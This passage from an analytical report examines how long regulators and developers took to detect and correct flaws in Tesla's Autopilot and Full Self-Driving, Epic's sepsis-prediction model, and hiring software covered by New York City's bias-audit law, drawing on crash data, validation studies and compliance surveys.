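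NHTSA then asked what misuse Tesla had foreseen. Tesla's engineers had considered that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. The agency called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", but concluded that Tesla's safeguards dealt with the risk. These safeguards included a September 2016 update that disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored the warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation on 19 January 2017, adding that the closure did not mean it had found that no defect existed.

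NHTSA's closing report also included a figure that favoured Tesla, a fall of almost 40% in crashes with airbag deployments per mile after Autosteer was installed. According to the footnotes, NHTSA counted all miles before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had driven any distance before installation. The figure therefore compares cars with and without the feature, and is weak evidence of how safe they were while using it.

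The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot regulate manufacturers, reached a different view of the same crash. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, adopted on 12 September 2017, the board held that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage for so long. It recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those restrictions. The recommendations were not binding, and Tesla did not recall its cars over the weakness the board had identified until six years later.

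### The crash-reporting order

Until 2021, NHTSA depended on complaints, news reports and its own requests for data to learn of crashes involving driver assistance. In June of that year, it issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting. The order covers manufacturers and operators of cars with Level 2 systems or more advanced automated driving, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021).

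Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* sets out the reporting deadlines that applied until 2025. If the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, the company had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. It had five days to report other crashes in which an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. Both deadlines ran from when the company received notice of the crash, even if that notice was an unverified allegation.

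NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* attributes the investigation of August 2021 to an accumulation of earlier crashes. Digital Trends puts the initial number at 11, all at emergency scenes marked by lights, flares or cones. The order did not prompt the investigation, but it supplied much of the later evidence. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), 421 of the 467 crashes that the agency finally judged relevant appeared in reports under the order or in the media. Only 12, or about one in 40, appeared in complaints from vehicle owners.

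### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. It analysed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators studied onboard video, event recorders and data logs in depth for 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. For the other 510 crashes, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

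| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left its lane | 111 |
| Set aside | 489 |
| Total | 956 |

The agency set aside crashes if the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It also set aside 75 crashes involving the test version of FSD.

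NHTSA attributed 14 deaths to the problem, all of which occurred in 13 of the 211 frontal crashes. This count is conservative, since it excludes another 16 fatal crashes, 4 of which were set aside because investigators could not determine what had happened.

NHTSA inferred driver inattention from how long the hazard had been in view and how late drivers responded. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where it could establish how long the hazard had been in view, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

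The inference is convincing for hazards that were visible for many seconds. It is weaker for the 8 crashes where the hazard appeared less than two seconds before impact, because even an alert driver might only have made the collision less severe. A sample of crashes also cannot show how often attentive drivers using Autopilot prevented a crash.

Many of the drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so NHTSA looked for the fault in the checks themselves. It found that, compared with other manufacturers, Tesla monitored drivers weakly while making Autopilot easy to switch on and placing few limits on where it could operate. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver corrected the car's path, which gave drivers a reason to avoid small corrections. The other systems that NHTSA tested allowed the correction and then resumed. The agency added that the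 name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust, although in 2017 it had treated objections to the name as outside its investigation.

One of the crashes closely resembled the one near Williston. In July 2023 a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a highway, and NHTSA again concluded that an attentive driver would have seen it in time. In 2017 the agency had accepted that warnings were enough to address foreseeable inattention, but by 2024 it had hundreds of cases in which they had not been enough.

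### Crash rates and missing data

Tesla generally responds to criticism by saying that its systems lower crash rates. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports the company's latest figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles driven with FSD on, over 12 months, and estimated one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. By these figures, cars using FSD travel about nine times as far per major collision. Nobody has independently audited the numbers.

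The comparison with the average driver does not isolate the effect of FSD, because Teslas are newer than most cars and drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla reports one major collision per 2.0 million miles for its cars driven manually with active safety features on. Compared with that figure, FSD's advantage falls to a factor of three, some of which may still reflect easier roads or weather. The FSD figure also measures the software and the supervising driver together, so every crash that an alert driver prevents improves it.

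Crash counts also depend on the time window used. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on in the last five seconds before impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. In NHTSA's detailed review, 43 of the 55 crashes after an accidental override of Autosteer happened within five seconds of the override, so a five-second rule would have excluded up to 12.

NHTSA cannot settle the dispute with its own data. The order does not require companies to report the miles driven with a system on, so the agency can count crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Tesla's remote data are also incomplete. NHTSA found that the company mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had deployed, and an airbag deployed in only 18% of police-recorded crashes in 2021. Tesla could miss even a severe crash if the car's antenna was damaged or it had no mobile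 signal.

Uneven data can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they probably missed more of them than Tesla did. The agency therefore based its conclusion on the circumstances of the crashes (whether a hazard had been visible, for how long, and what the driver did) rather than on a simple comparison of report counts. This evidence supports a finding that the design allowed avoidable crashes. That finding is compatible with a low overall crash rate, because a system can prevent many ordinary collisions and still have a defect that causes fatal ones.

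### The recall and the length of the delays

NHTSA presented its findings to Tesla in late 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars and said that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Digital Trends reports that Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. Tesla made the changes through an update that didn't require a workshop visit. The update made the warnings more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks on the driver, and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

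The detection delay was about seven months if the Williston crash counts as the first credible warning. The decision delay was 91 months. NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash eight months after the driver's death, opened its next investigation 55 months later, and obtained the recall 28 months after that. Although NHTSA had full powers and the Dutch authority received false answers, NHTSA took more than twice as long to obtain a correction as the Dutch authority took to reach its finding on the childcare model.

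The long pause between the investigations mattered mainly because Tesla was selling cars quickly. The 2016 investigation covered 43,781 cars and the recall covered 46 times as many, a doubling roughly every 15 months. The number of cars is only a rough measure of exposure, because some owners rarely used Autopilot.

A manufacturer can deliver a software update to a fleet within days or weeks, but the correction is complete only if the update works. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it also opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, because crashes had continued in updated cars and the agency had concerns from its own tests. Digital Trends' chronology, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome for the query. If the remedy proves inadequate, the correction delay will already have exceeded two and a half years.

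Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is a similar case. It recalled its software in 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and it updated the entire fleet by November. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA later opened a recall query because most of the incidents had occurred after the update.

In August 2025 a Florida jury in a civil case found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and awarded about $243 million in damages against the company. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. An award that large gives a manufacturer a strong reason to change its design, but the verdict came six years after the crash, and damages do not by themselves change the software in other cars.

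### The 2025 amendment

In April 2025 NHTSA amended the reporting order, effective 16 June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the amendment significantly eases some obligations. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) confirms that they must still update a report in the following month if they learn something materially new.

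The change in scope probably matters more than the deadline. A Level 2 crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed. It has to involve a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user. A crash in which a car drifts off a wet road and hits a barrier may now be missing from the federal data, although loss of grip was one of the three patterns that NHTSA identified in the Autopilot crashes. The four extra days add little delay when the agency needs years to decide, which is also relevant to the reporting deadlines in newer AI laws.

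NHTSA defends the amendment as a way to concentrate on useful reports. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 working hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. With about 110 companies reporting, the current total averages about 175 hours each. The reduction is small for a carmaker. NHTSA rejected a proposal to drop Level 2 systems from the order because their reports had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require mileage or independent verification, saying the order is "an early-warning mechanism" that was not designed to compare technologies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

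### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

The reporting order prompted one of the current FSD investigations. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, and it allegedly fails to detect when their view is impaired, or warns the driver too late. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records nine crashes, one fatal. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it had examined Autopilot before the recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

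Reports can arrive late even under a strict deadline. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency suspects that some went unreported.

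In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency demanded monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024, which is needed to calculate crash rates and was missing from the crash reports. It also asked Tesla to explain 15 public statements about FSD. In one, a driver had asked about texting at the wheel, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla had to answer by 12 August or face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

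Several other inquiries concern the same family of products:

- In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD, including running red lights and crossing into opposing lanes. It covers 2.88 million cars, and by March 2026 the agency was examining 58 incidents, according to Electrek.
- A separate inquiry concerns Tesla's reporting of crashes. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* described it as still open in 2026.
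- In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, gives the size of that fleet as about 1,000.

Outsiders cannot easily check the individual cases. In the reports TechRadar describes, Tesla blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was suitable for the system, calling them confidential business information. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a car was using Autopilot or FSD.

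First accounts of a crash can overstate or understate the role of driver assistance. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the car was said to have been using driver assistance. In July, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD). On 13 October another Tesla struck a parked patrol car at a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

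Tesla keeps releasing new versions of FSD while NHTSA is still examining crashes that happened under much older ones. On 21 November 2026 the company announced that it had begun sending version 15 to customers and planned a wide release for December. It claims that the new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but it has not defined such a case or named the baseline.

Frequent updates can shorten the interval if they remove a fault before the regulator reaches a decision. Electrek reported that Tesla issued six updates while NHTSA was investigating Summon, a feature that moves a parked Tesla without anyone at the wheel. But NHTSA tracks and publishes how a manufacturer carries out a correction only as part of a recall. If Tesla changes FSD without a recall, the agency has to ask what the update did, as it did in July 2026, and then check whether the fault remains.

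## A sepsis-prediction model in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients do better if doctors give antibiotics and fluids early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) estimates that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

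In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in their hospitals.

### How the model worked and spread

The first version of the model was a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item of patient data by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small, which helps keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data used to build it. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

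Every 15 minutes, the software scored each patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100. If the score passed a threshold, staff received an alert.

Hospitals could easily adopt the model because it was part of a records system they already used. They reached full-scale deployment on different dates, from 2018 onwards. The model lacked adequate external validation, which is a test on patients whose data was not used to build it, preferably run by people other than the developer.

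### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, when an alert gives staff no new information, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

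The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documentation gave values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. MedCity News (2021) misread it as the share of patients the model classified correctly, 63%. A model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% of the Michigan stays correctly while missing every case of sepsis.

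Three other measures describe the model's performance at the alert threshold a hospital sets. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, was 33%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, was 83%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, was 12%. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 hospital stays.

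| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff would receive alerts about 181 patients, of whom roughly one in eight would have sepsis. False alarms outnumber correct ones mainly because sepsis is uncommon. Even a modest error rate among the 930 patients without sepsis produces more alerts than the 70 patients with it can.

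The 47 patients without an alert may still have been treated, because doctors and nurses also look for sepsis. For the same reason, clinicians had already recognised sepsis in many of the 23 patients whom the model correctly flagged. Wong and colleagues found that only 7% of the sepsis patients were people whom the model had flagged and clinicians had missed. In the example, that is about 5 of the 181 people flagged.

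The burden looks heavier when measured in alerts instead of patients, because a patient scored every 15 minutes can trigger many alerts. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, gives a figure of about 109 alerts per true case at Michigan. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the correct ones.

The study is strong evidence that the alerts performed poorly at Michigan, but it covered only that one academic health system and did not measure whether the model changed how many patients died.

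### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. Singh considered them imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

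The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had already noticed the problem. A test that counts such scores as correct predictions overstates the model's ability to give early warning.

Epic replied that customers could find accuracy measurements and information about the model's training on its UserWeb, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hospitals therefore had some of the evidence, but outside researchers could not examine it. Epic's own figures on those pages gave little reason for alarm, and a reader would have had grounds for doubt only after asking how Epic had defined a sepsis case.

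*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) later tested the original model in two county emergency departments in Houston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several such studies. The lowest value is slightly worse than chance, and the highest matches Epic's best figure. A hospital could not have used Epic's or Michigan's figures to learn how well the model worked on its own patients.

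### Harm that leaves no visible trace

When the model misses a case of sepsis, the patient has no clear sign that the software failed. Sepsis kills many patients who receive good care, so when a patient deteriorates after a low score, the family sees a severe infection and the doctor cannot know whether an alert would have changed the outcome. By contrast, a Tesla that hits a truck leaves a wreck and usually a data log, and the Dutch parents knew that the tax administration was demanding their money.

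Staff can see false alarms, but each one takes up only a few minutes, so they have little reason to report it. They cannot calculate the model's sensitivity from one bedside, because that requires going through the records of thousands of patients, deciding who had sepsis and when it began, and comparing the result with the model's scores at the time.

Even this comparison can make the model look more accurate than it is. The usual research definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A patient whom both the model and the doctors overlooked may have no such orders and would then count as not having sepsis. A false alarm can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case. Participants in NIST's workshop had listed the lack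 of known correct answers among the barriers to monitoring, and here the software can also influence which patients are recorded as having sepsis.

### Who could have checked

Epic had the data and expertise to test the model, but also an interest in selling it. No general rule required hospitals to test it before use, although they had the patients to do so and could switch off its alerts. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the Michigan study, called for external validation before such models came into wide clinical use, and for health systems to support data scientists who could do the work.

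The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can demand evidence about software that counts as a device. But in December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision-support software from the definition. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, for example test results in a patient's record.
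- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a proprietary sepsis score to meet, because nurses cannot see the calculation and may have little time to check it anyway. Epic released its model two years after the Act, while the FDA was still revising its interpretation. In 2022, when the model had been in use for about four years, the agency issued guidance saying that software giving a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for the exemption.

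### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

The first large independent test came more than three years later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and compared both versions on the same patients, with thresholds set so that each caught 60% of sepsis cases.

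| Measure across the four systems | Original model | Redesigned model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. When the researchers tested, on paper, a rule that suppresses repeat alerts for eight hours, it greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

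The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases without any visible malfunction. The redesigned model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The published accuracy therefore does not apply to those patients.

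Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate patients or individual scores. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the redesigned model's AUC at Michigan was 0.82 per patient but 0.72 per prediction, even when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted as a positive outcome. The per-patient method credits the model for a high score at any point before sepsis begins, even if most of its scores were uninformative. The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

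These studies have not yet shown that the redesign saves lives. All four health systems also adjusted the model to their own patients first, so the results are little evidence of how it performs in hospitals that install it unchanged.

### How long the delays lasted

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Full-scale deployment | from 2018, hospital by hospital |
| First credible public warning | June 2021 |
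| Decision to act | no later than November 2022, when Epic released the redesign |
| Correction in effect | incomplete in August 2025 |

The detection delay was between 30 and 41 months for the first hospitals, depending on when in 2018 they began. The Michigan data ended in October 2019, and analysis, writing and publication took 20 of those months. A hospital that routinely compared alerts with outcomes could have had similar evidence within a year.

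The decision delay was at most 17 months, much shorter than for Autopilot. But the decision was made by the developer, Epic, which offered customers a replacement without withdrawing the original. In August 2025, 33 months after the redesign, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Michigan used the original model for live alerts until it switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their findings. According to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, the four health systems did not first run both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for clinical care. This dependence is a small example of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. A hospital may reasonably prefer a weak alert to none while it waits for a better one, but each month of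 waiting exposes more patients to the weak model. Nobody has published how many patients the original model scored.

### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published the best available evidence on local testing in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Using a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, they found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. By these figures, about a quarter of all US hospitals used predictive models without testing any for accuracy locally.

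MedTech Dive reports that 79% of the hospitals using models had some from their records vendor, as with Epic's. It also reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own or had more money and technical staff. But hospitals that buy models have more need of local tests to be safe, because those models were built on other hospitals' patients.

ASTP (2025), a federal brief, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most said they evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. The survey probably overstates hospitals' oversight, because they reported on themselves and a hospital that had tested a scheduling model could answer yes without having examined its sepsis alerts.

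### Federal rules in 2026

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency deleted the 2022 statement about risk scores and issued the new text without asking for public comment. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

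The change probably does not exempt sepsis alerts from regulation. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing, officials gave the example of software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease. They would not regulate it as a device unless it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A model meant to warn of sepsis hours ahead seems to fall under the same rule. The officials' reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows when there is no time to consider other information. This bias includes failing to act because no alert appeared, which is a risk whenever a model misses a case of sepsis.

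Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said where its line falls between 24 hours and the distant future. The guidance is also non-binding, and a hospital cannot tell from it whether a particular model works. Even FDA clearance often rests on limited evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices.

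A second set of rules, issued in December 2023, required developers of certified records systems to give users information about predictive tools, including how to use them, their known risks and how the developer maintains them. The rules came from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, which certifies these systems. Hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, more than six years after Epic began selling its first sepsis model.

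ONC proposed to remove these requirements in December 2025. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. In the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts but abolished the disclosure requirements and the related duty to manage risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, just under two years after the duties began.

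National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC relied partly on developers' statements that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is plausible, since a nurse on a busy ward has no time to study how a model was trained, but the people who choose, test and configure models for a whole hospital are more likely to read it, and a few of them could use it on behalf of thousands of patients. ONC also expects developers to spend the money they save on innovation.

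Disclosure alone would probably not have exposed the original sepsis model's flaws, since Epic already gave its customers accuracy figures. But it would have helped a hospital's analysts decide what to test, for instance by telling them how the developer had defined a sepsis case. Hospitals that want such information will now have to get it through their contracts, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A large academic system may be able to insist on it, but a small hospital that buys off-the-shelf models has less bargaining power and fewer people who could use the information.

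## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Many employers use software to score, rank or filter job applicants. Rejected applicants seldom learn whether software contributed to the decision, so a biased tool can run for years without a complaint. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, called that enforcement ineffective.

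### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

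A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year.

The duties fall on employers, although most lease the software from a vendor. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. Auditors may not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either, but they don't need the city's approval. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

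### The impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The city's rules include an invented example with 2,571 applicants. Four of its groups, all non-Hispanic, appear here.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
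| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

For Black men, the calculation is 95/226 divided by 215/412, or 0.81. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. In the city's example, only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8. So few of them applied that selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

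An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include these 17 women. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. The employer could publish this result and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Other laws, enforced by other agencies, prohibit discrimination.

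An audit under Local Law 144 also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not test for age bias. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, settled its first case about biased hiring software, which had automatically rejected older applicants.

### Twenty months from passage to enforcement

The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, first had to write rules explaining what a bias audit was. It published a draft in September 2022, just over three months before the law took effect. On 9 December it postponed enforcement to 15 April 2023 because of the volume of public comments, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The department published a second draft that month and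 the final rules in April, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The transitional period therefore lasted almost 20 months, during which employers could keep using unaudited tools without penalty. Some of that time went into necessary work, such as defining when an auditor is independent. But the department was also badly prepared. Its commissioner at the time told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task.

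### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in an employment decision. The final rules define this phrase narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

An employer that bases 60% of its hiring decision on a software score and 40% on an interview needs an audit, but one that reverses the weights does not, even if both lease the same product. Only the employers know the weights, and many hiring managers have probably never written them down. A recruiter who opens only the 50 highest-ranked of 1,000 applications has arguably relied on the software alone to reject the other 950, but the employer may still describe the ranking as one factor among several.

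The narrow definition gives employers a reason to rely less on software. It also resembles the treatment of the Dutch childcare model, which fell outside the restrictions on automated decisions because an official reviewed the selected files. In both cases, the legal duty depended on how much a person contributed to the decision, which outsiders could not observe.

Wright and colleagues add that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that it is exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion on this point "unfettered".

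### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers what the students had missed.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
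|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample does not represent all the city's employers. Most companies on the list had hired Cornell graduates or were leading internship providers. The researchers also added employers from an earlier search for audits, which probably raised the rate. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants by email or post.

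The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such software, may consider its software exempt, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that post audits but cannot tell how many others were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed some behaviour.

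Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because a low ratio is useful evidence for the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines.

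### Enforcement by complaint

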